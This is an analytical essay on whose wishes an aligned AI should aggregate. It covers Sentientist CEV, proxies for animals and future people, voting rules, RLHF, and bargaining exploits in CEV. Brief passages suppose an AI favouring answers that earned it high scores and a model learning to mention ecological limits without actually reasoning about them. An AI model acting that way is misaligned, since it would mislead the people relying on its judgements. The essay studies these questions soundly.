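In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret proposes that the AI extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including wild and farmed animals and any digital minds that can feel. Moret calls this Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or SCEV.

The argument begins with two narrower versions of CEV. One would extrapolate only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that built the AI, and the other only the wishes of men. Both the executive and the men might come to care about everybody equally after ideal reflection. Most people would still reject both versions if they could have ordinary CEV, because those left out would depend entirely on the goodwill of those included. Moret thinks animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV.

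Their position may be worse, since people tend to care most about those who resemble them. Moret asks readers to imagine a world in which men kept everyone else in conditions like those of factory farms and killed nearly all of them before adulthood. A men-only CEV would look more dangerous in that world than it does in ours. Humans treat farm animals this way, which is some evidence about what humans' extrapolated wishes might allow. The evidence is limited, because CEV is supposed to correct for ignorance and thoughtlessness, and much of the demand for factory-farmed meat may depend on both.

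Moret's second argument is about suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. A civilisation with a superintelligence might spread wild animals to other planets because its members love nature, or accidentally carry microbes there that eventually evolve into animals. It might also create minds that can suffer, either in detailed simulations or as programs within the AI itself. Non-human beings would be the most likely victims because digital minds are easy to copy, wild populations keep going without help, and perhaps nobody would be sure that either was suffering. Humans, by contrast, would resist and could say that they were in pain.

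Because the possible harm is so large, Moret thinks even a small chance of it matters a great deal. A 1% chance of a thousand times as much suffering as there has ever been on Earth is equivalent, on average, to ten times that total. But the same arithmetic applies to accidents with SCEV. In one of Moret's examples, an AI creates huge numbers of digital minds because it values them, but fails to detect their suffering. In another, an error reverses the AI's goal, so that it does the opposite of what every sentient being wants. Pressing for SCEV might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. Moret concludes that there are very strong reasons for SCEV, but that it is unclear whether anyone should try to implement it.

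Another objection is that SCEV would be undemocratic because most people would vote against it. Moret replies that, under the all-affected principle, animals should be included because the AI's decisions would affect them too. If the builders had chosen the base a few generations ago, by what seemed socially acceptable then, they would probably have left out many powerless humans. This is a good reason not to choose the base by what feels natural today. But there is still a practical problem, because the people who would have to agree to SCEV are the ones who would lose influence under it.

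### Counting beings only once they exist

SCEV is meant to cover future beings as well as present ones. Moret proposes that, at each moment, the AI act on the combined wishes of the beings that exist then. If its action brings new beings into existence, the AI adds their wishes before making its next decision.

Under the obvious alternative, which is to satisfy everyone who will exist after the action, the AI could choose whom to satisfy by creating them. Suppose the base consists of eight billion people with complicated wishes, and the AI creates 800 billion digital minds that want only to see a light switched on. Switching on the light would then satisfy 99% of the base, whatever happened to the people. Under Moret's rule, the AI could create these minds only if the wishes of those already in the base supported it. Moret expects that they would not, because idealised people and animals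 would understand that the newcomers were about to take over.

The rule prevents the AI from packing the base, but the members of the base might still do so. A group with enough influence could ask for new minds that shared its wishes, and each new mind would add to the group's influence at the next decision. Its opponents would foresee this and resist, but the group would also foresee how much it could gain. The outcome would depend on the rules for bargaining between them.

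Future beings would also join the base too late to influence the decisions that shaped their world. This matters less for suffering that the AI can stop. If the AI had filled a planet with animals in pain, the animals' wishes would count as soon as they existed, and Moret thinks the AI would almost certainly end their suffering. In the valley, people born a century after the dam would join when the reservoir was already full of silt and the salmon were gone. The AI could perhaps clear the silt, but if the salmon run had died out, their votes would not bring it back. For such irreversible losses, future people would depend on the goodwill of those alive earlier, as they do under ordinary CEV.

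### Foxes, rabbits and ants

Arbital warns that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and some animals plainly want to kill others. Moret answers that the victims' wishes would be extrapolated too, and that the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. If a fox wants to hunt and 50 rabbits each want to avoid being eaten, all with strength 100, the rabbits' wishes add up to 5,000 against the fox's 100.

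This is a fair answer to the fear that predators would turn the AI into a killer. But the AI would still have to feed the fox something else, and then limit the number of rabbits so that they didn't starve. If it did this for every species, it would turn the wild into something like the zoo that Donaldson and Kymlicka feared. Many people would vote against that, and perhaps many animals would too, if they understood it.

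The same weighting by numbers that protects rabbits from foxes could let ants outweigh people. By one estimate there are 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every person. If the AI gave an ant's wishes a millionth of the weight of a person's, ants would still outweigh humanity by 2.5 to 1. Moret would include every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and ants may well qualify. The AI could weight ants' wishes by the chance that they feel anything and by how strongly they would feel it. But small changes in those figures would decide whether ants or people controlled the outcome, and someone would have to choose how to set them before the AI began.

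### Is an idealised squirrel still the squirrel?

CEV is what people would want if the AI extrapolated them as they wish. Fred already believes that hatred is a bad reason to kill and would like to be rid of it, so he supplies the direction of his own extrapolation. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self". A squirrel presumably has no opinion about whether it should become less fearful, more patient or better informed, so if an AI makes the model squirrel wiser, the idea of wisdom has to come from somebody else.

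Moret replies that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that extrapolation would give both people and animals the abilities they lack. This is true of the result, but the objection is about the starting point. Before extrapolation, a person, unlike an animal, can say what kinds of reflection they would trust, even without knowing where reflection will lead.

Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with babies. He thought that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old only from its own mind, the result might be a strange super-infant rather than an adult, because the idea that babies should grow into adults comes from their genes and their parents. He raised the same worry about people with Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call a rescue. For the woman in the care home, who at least left a letter, the AI could start from her present mind or from her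 mind when she wrote it ten years ago, and the two might want different things. Yudkowsky preferred to leave such questions to humanity's combined volition, which makes other people the proxies again.

The first step of extrapolation is the easiest to apply to squirrels. A squirrel searching an empty tree would go to the next one if it knew the nuts were there, just as Fred would choose box B, and people can check this by showing it both trees. Later steps can't be tested this way. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if the person would agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it, but nobody can explain such a wish to a squirrel. If the extrapolation gave a squirrel an understanding of death, winter and property law, it might produce a wish for a longer life, a warmer climate or a forest of its own, and no real squirrel could confirm or reject the result.

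The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that CEV would replace humanity with an improved version. Moret replies that the AI would change only its models, and that even real enhancements could preserve an animal's identity. On one theory, a squirrel remains the same individual as long as its bodily processes continue. On another, it must keep its memories and dispositions while it gradually gains new abilities. These theories give good reason to think that a squirrel could survive becoming cleverer, but they do not show that the cleverer squirrel would speak for the ordinary one.

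New York's highest court faced a version of this question in the case of John Storar, who had the understanding of a small child, and refused to ask what he would have wanted if he were competent. Fred's model is also a different being from Fred, but Fred can object to its output. Because a squirrel can't object, its model is better understood as a new proxy whose character the designers have chosen.

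Designers could build several idealised squirrels by different methods and compare them. If one method made the squirrel more sociable and another made it more territorial, the two versions would probably make different requests, and nothing about the real squirrel would show which was right. Where all the versions agreed, the designers could be more confident that the result did not depend on their method. But the versions would probably agree mainly about pain, hunger and fear, which a careful observer could have learned about from an ordinary squirrel, so idealisation would add little to the most reliable results.

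For this reason, the best parts of Moret's case may not require extrapolating what animals would want. An AI could follow human wishes under a fixed rule against causing intense suffering to any being. *Position* (2026), which criticises CEV for making everything depend on what humanity would want, proposes limits that even extrapolated wishes could not override. Those limits concern accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, so a rule about suffering would need a separate defence. Yudkowsky refused to write any rights into the first version of CEV because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. A rule against intense suffering seems more likely to be right than most. To follow it, though, the AI would have to recognise suffering in a salmon or a digital mind, and people would have to decide what evidence it should accept.

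## Who would appoint proxies for an AI's aggregation

Before an AI can combine many wishes into one aim, people have to decide whose wishes it will combine and how. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides this decision into standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what each of them values) and aggregation (how to turn the results into one view the AI can act on).

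Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the AI needs a starting answer before it can consult anyone. He compares this with women's suffrage, which men first had to vote for. Designers who defer to society to avoid making moral decisions must therefore still make at least three. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

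### Where proxies come in

Suppose the regional government asks an AI to recommend a decision on the dam by combining the wishes of everyone the dam affects. Salmon cannot ask for standing, so somebody has to argue for their standing before the AI's designers start work. Baum gives the example of robots that manage livestock. If the robots learn their values only from people, they may continue or worsen the animals' bad treatment, since a robot that learns from the farm's managers may lack a farmhand's sympathy. Robots that also learn from the animals may treat them better, or in an extreme case conclude that they should go free, which gives a farm's owner a reason to leave the animals out.

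Proxies matter most in measurement. Cows and frogs cannot fill in questionnaires, and people not yet born have no behaviour to observe. Baum thinks asking a proxy may be the only method left. Designers have to choose the proxy and decide what to ask. Surrogates tend to choose more cautiously than they expect the patient would, so an AI that asked a patient's daughter what her mother would want might get a different answer than if it asked her what to do.

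Even people who can speak give answers that depend on how their views are measured. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worth nothing. A designer who chooses the method therefore largely decides how the AI will treat the next century.

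Proxies for the same being can also disagree, so the AI has to combine their answers. If the designers have already fixed how much weight the salmon get as a group, adding proxies changes what the AI learns about salmon but not how much salmon count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters that works equally well for 23 proxies. The proxies might rank three ways of spending money on the salmon: building a hatchery, removing old weirs, or planting trees to shade the water.

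| Proxies | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hatchery | Weir removal | Trees |
| 4 | Hatchery | Trees | Weir removal |
| 9 | Weir removal | Trees | Hatchery |
| 4 | Trees | Hatchery | Weir removal |
| 2 | Trees | Weir removal | Hatchery |

If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, trees win with 25 points, against 24 for weir removal and 20 for the hatchery. Another rule eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. That rule eliminates trees, and the hatchery then beats weir removal by 12 to 11.

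In head-to-head votes, the hatchery beats weir removal by 12 to 11, weir removal beats trees by 13 to 10, and trees beat the hatchery by 15 to 8, so no option beats both of the others. A third rule discards the narrowest of these results, so weir removal wins. Whoever chooses the rule can therefore decide the outcome, even if all 23 proxies are honest and well informed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids this kind of trouble entirely. Suppose a rule works for every possible set of rankings of three or more options, always produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two. Then one person's preferences must always prevail.

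A proxy who speaks for several kinds of being has to combine their interests too. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on trust law, which requires trustees with conflicting loyalties to be impartial. That duty would stop a proxy for the whole river from ignoring the ducks, but it would not settle whether the ducks' gain from a reservoir outweighs the salmon's loss.

### Who shapes today's models

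The standard way to train a language model to behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies to the same request and choose the better one by criteria such as helpfulness. The developer uses their choices to train a second model to score replies, and adjusts the main model to earn high scores. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the people doing this work up to 2024 came from online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, from contractors such as Scale AI, and from purpose-built platforms. Hens count in this process only if the people comparing replies care about them or are told to consider them.

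Pooling the answers can also hide minority views. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite evidence that the standard method can give minority groups too little weight. If only a few of the people comparing replies object to cages for hens, the finished model may barely reflect their objection.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing these people more carefully. Developers could draw a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let everyone affected elect representatives. People could also delegate their say to someone they trust, who could then pass it on. All these methods need people who can answer, vote or delegate. In a footnote, Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals might need "dedicated others" to represent them, but don't say who would appoint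 these representatives.

Developers also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks external reviewers. Anthropic treats the text as the final authority on its vision for Claude and expects to revise it.

The constitution distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should give weight to, from others whose interests it should consider. If a user asks about a dam, the user is a principal, but the salmon in the river can only belong to the second group. Because the constitution includes animal welfare among the values to weigh, Claude has to judge what is good for the salmon when it answers. In effect, Anthropic has made Claude an informal proxy for the animals its answers affect, and the company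 also trains and replaces Claude.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi proposes that Anthropic always consult two advisers about changes to the constitution: Amanda Askell, one of its lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus. Anthropic would say publicly if it overrode either. This would make changes easier to notice, but neither adviser is independent of the company.

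OpenAI's rules for its models include a Chain of Command for resolving conflicts between instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of those instructions. OpenAI says it does not train models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern is reasonable, and the Chain of Command may reduce how far the company imposes its own views. But animals and future people cannot give instructions, so their interests have to reach the model some other way. As Baum would point out, deciding how much those interests count is still a moral choice.

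### Feedback from the Earth

Morris and Peng propose adding ecological evidence to training, in what they call Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback. The developer would reward a model for taking account of what the planet's systems need to stay stable, as well as what people prefer. The evidence would come from five sources:

- scientific limits for nine processes, known as planetary boundaries
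- computer models of how the Earth responds to human activity
- Indigenous peoples' ecological knowledge, under their control and with their consent
- databases of the environmental effects of products from manufacture to disposal
- sensors that record current conditions

In Morris and Peng's example, a company asks an AI to plan production for the highest quarterly profit. A model trained only on human feedback would recommend the most profitable plan. Their model would also look up the plan's effects on carbon emissions, water and wildlife, and show the trade-offs, but leave the decision to people.

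The proposal draws on the history of environmental treaties. Morris and Peng argue that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked because scientists could measure the damage, expert panels fed their findings into binding amendments, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. The Convention on Biological Diversity had vaguer targets and weak enforcement, and by 2020 its members had not fully met any of their 20 main targets. Morris and Peng conclude that lasting representation needs credible knowledge, authorised representatives, measurable signals and the power to change decisions.

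Morris and Peng's scheme is strongest on measurement. A sensor can show that a river is too warm without anyone having to guess at another being's wishes. But a stable ecosystem can contain much suffering, and none of the planetary boundaries measures whether a hen is in pain. Morris and Peng also accept that combining carbon, extinctions and fresh water into one score requires value judgements, and that a model might learn to talk about ecological limits without reasoning about them.

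To check for this, they want an independent evaluation organisation to build a test with experts in ecology and animal welfare. It would measure, for example, whether a model mentions environmental harm unprompted. The examiner would be separate from the developer, but somebody would still have to choose the examiner and the experts.

### Six possible appointers

Several published proposals offer parts of a solution. Conitzer and colleagues suggest ways to select people who give feedback, Dobson's proxy electorate would choose members of parliament, and Yudkowsky's CEV would draw an AI's aims from humanity's extrapolated wishes. None sets out how to appoint proxies for animals or future people in an AI's aggregation, so the comparison below is analysis based on these proposals and on the record of political proxies.

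| Appointer | Conflict of interest | Who could remove a bad proxy | Who chose the appointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Wants to release and sell its model | The developer, which could also remove a good one | Founders and investors |
| A government | Wants votes, taxes and cheap electricity | Ministers or parliament | Living voters |
| A randomly chosen citizens' assembly | Members pay today's bills and mostly eat meat | A later assembly, if someone convenes one | A lottery whose rules the organisers wrote |
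| Advocacy groups | Need donors and public victories | The groups' members or donors | Themselves, or whoever decides which groups qualify |
| Humanity's extrapolated wishes | People may still put themselves first after reflection | Only the same extrapolated wishes | The programmers who chose the base and the method |
| An AI | May favour its developer or answers that earned it high scores | The developer, as long as it keeps control | Whoever trained the AI |

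A developer that appointed its own proxy could act on the proxy's advice immediately, but a proxy who argued for delaying a profitable release would be criticising their own employer. Governments can force a developer to listen, but their record with proxies is mixed. Israel, for example, abolished its commissioner for future generations.

An assembly chosen by lottery is harder to capture in advance because nobody knows who will be picked. But its organisers still choose the experts who address it, and the lottery cannot include future people. Advocacy groups usually know and care most about the animals, but somebody has to decide which groups are genuine, since Portuguese bullfighters would also apply to represent bulls.

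Nobody could use humanity's extrapolated wishes to appoint the first proxies, because working out those wishes would require a very capable AI, and someone would already have had to decide how to train it. The same problem applies to Moret's Sentientist CEV.

An AI could compare the predictions of thousands of candidate proxies with records of animals' behaviour, which no human committee has time to do. But if an AI picks the proxies whose answers train its successor, a mistake about animals can pass from one model to the next without anyone outside noticing.

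Anyone with an interest in the outcome would try to influence the appointments. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* examines how people could bias an AI by changing the values it combines. A dam-building company that could not alter the AI might instead help its friends become the salmon's proxies.

The authority to appoint a proxy always comes, directly or indirectly, from living people who already have power. With women's suffrage this problem was temporary, because women could vote once men had admitted them. Salmon will never be able to correct the people who admitted them, so others have to keep the ability to do it on their behalf.

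Splitting the job of appointing proxies seems better than trusting any one appointer. Advocacy groups and universities could nominate candidates, and independent scientists could test how well each candidate predicts what animals choose. A citizens' assembly could then appoint proxies from those who passed. The developer would have to publish its reasons for rejecting a proxy's advice but could not dismiss the proxy. Removing a proxy could require two bodies to agree, as it does for the Whanganui's guardians.

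A developer would have to accept the scheme voluntarily or a legislature would have to impose it, so the regress remains. But the scheme would reduce the damage that one careless or corrupt appointer could do. For future people, the scientists would have no choices to test candidates against, so more would depend on the assembly's judgement.

### When more proxies help

Appointing several proxies for the same being can reduce error if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three proxies answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 68% of the time, the average for relatives predicting patients' wishes. All three are right 31% of the time (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68), and exactly two are right 44% of the time (3 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.32), so the majority is right about 76% of the time. With five proxies, the majority is right about 81% of the time.

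If a shared bias leads all the proxies to make the same mistakes, however, five are no better than one. Real proxies probably share some mistakes but not all. Suppose that in 16% of cases something misleads every proxy, such as a textbook they have all read. In the other 84% they err independently, each just often enough to keep its own accuracy at 68% across all cases.

| Number of proxies | All errors independent | Half of each proxy's errors shared | All errors shared |
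|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 76% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 68% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 84% | 68% |

The partly shared errors make little difference with three or five proxies, but with 101 they set a ceiling of 84% that appointing more cannot raise. Finding a proxy who had not read the textbook would help more. This is a reason to use several appointers, since a single ministry will tend to pick people who think alike. Copies of one language model are an extreme case, and a hundred of them may be no more useful than one.

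The calculation also assumes that each proxy is right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35% of the time, and among five, 32%. Nobody knows whether a typical proxy for salmon is right more than half the time on questions harder than whether salmon need cold water.

Baum notes that people often defend using many opinions by saying that a crowd gives better answers than an individual. But this defense needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd itself. Choice tests could provide one for some questions about animals, but not for a panel speaking for people in the next century.

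### A parliament of delegates

Proxies also have to bargain with everyone else's representatives, and the rules for that bargaining could matter more than how accurate the proxies are. Yudkowsky's later account of CEV borrows a method that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for a different problem, how one person should act when they cannot decide between several moral theories. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

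Under ordinary majority rule, if 51 of 100 delegates represented one theory, they would never need to compromise. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with every option's chance equal to its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes always wins. Ten delegates for the same theory then seem to have a 10% chance of getting their way, so the others have a reason to offer them something.

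Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply the method to the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 think only human welfare matters and favour pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs, 10 count the welfare of all animals, including clams, and 20 follow an absolute rule against eating pork. If the largest group decided alone, Kira would eat the pie.

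But the 40 care only mildly about dinner, while the other 60 strongly object to pork. Linguine with clams would upset the ten who count all animals. Nobody strongly objects to lentil curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on that. The pig and the clams would be spared, although they have no delegates of their own, because Kira takes seriously some theories that count them.

In the version for CEV, the delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes instead of moral theories. Arbital's claim that a committed minority could protect animals depends on this kind of bargaining. But aggregating across people is a different task from aggregating across theories. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, draws this distinction for AI generally. Some people want to hurt others, a problem that seldom has a parallel among the theories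 a person finds plausible.

Thomas Cederborg bases an objection on this difference in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want the AI to punish everyone else as severely as possible. Because all the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, the fanatics' votes seem to carry a real chance of that outcome. The others will accept a lesser punishment to avoid it, which can itself be horrific as long as the AI can think of something much worse.

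In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection as reason enough not to start negotiations from a random-dictator baseline, a lottery that picks one person to decide the future. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose the other 99% value getting their way at 1, getting nothing at 0 and living in that hell at −100. The lottery's expected value for them is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Getting nothing is slightly better, so they would let the 1% have the whole future in return for a promise not to hurt them.

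The obvious repairs have their own faults. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that removing the lottery would let a united 51% do anything they liked to the other 49%, even for a trivial benefit. A rule against leaving anyone worse off would forbid everything, because among billions of people any action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off.

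### Proxies with nothing to threaten

Cederborg wrote about people, but his argument has a troubling implication for animals and future generations. Suppose the salmon's proxies hold 1% of the votes, as the fanatics do. If the lottery picked them, they would free every river, which might leave other people with 0.9 instead of 1. The table compares what the other 99% would give up to avoid the lottery. Only the numbers in its first row come from Yudkowsky.

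| What the 1% would do if the lottery picked them | Value of this to the other 99% | What the 99% can expect from the lottery | The most they would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a hell for everyone else | −100 | −0.01 | Everything |
| Do serious but limited harm | −10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Free every river for salmon | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With equal votes, the fanatics can demand everything, while the salmon's proxies can demand at most a thousandth. A thousandth could still be valuable. If people lose almost nothing by removing a few weirs, and doing so doubles the number of salmon that spawn, both sides gain from a deal. The proxies would do badly only where people must give up a lot to help salmon, such as when they must choose between the salmon and the dam.

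The rules would also reward the wrong appointments. An appointer who wanted the most for salmon would do better to choose proxies who hated humanity, because people would concede more to keep them from power. A kind and reasonable proxy would be a weak negotiator. Proxies who cared about salmon would also be open to extortion, since a fanatic could threaten the fish.

Removing the lottery would end the extortion but leave the salmon's proxies with 1% of the votes and nothing to offer. They would matter only when the vote was nearly tied, or when enough people already cared about salmon. Future people's proxies would be in the same position. The people they speak for cannot strike, riot or refuse to pay taxes, as powerless groups have often done to force a majority to negotiate.

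Cederborg's own fix gives each person influence over wishes about them. The AI would ignore a wish about a man called Steve unless the wish showed concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. Cederborg proposes this for the people whose wishes the AI combines, but designers could extend it to animals. The AI would then ignore any wish to torment salmon. However, a proxy would have to decide what the salmon would approve of, and an angling club might argue that its wish for more fish to catch showed concern for them.

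A more serious limitation is that the rule protects against malice, while most harm to salmon comes from indifference. People want the dam for its electricity. Their wish isn't about salmon, so the AI would still count it, and the fish would die as a side effect.

A limit on harm, whatever the motive for the harm, would suit voiceless beings better. Wojtowicz and colleagues show mathematically how a developer could maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group. They tested their methods on human preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, and did not include animals. Under a similar cap for salmon, the AI could recommend the dam only if enough fish could still reach their spawning grounds. People would have to set the cap and choose who measured the harm, so the problem of appointment would remain. But a biologist can count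 the fish without threatening anyone, and other biologists can repeat the count.
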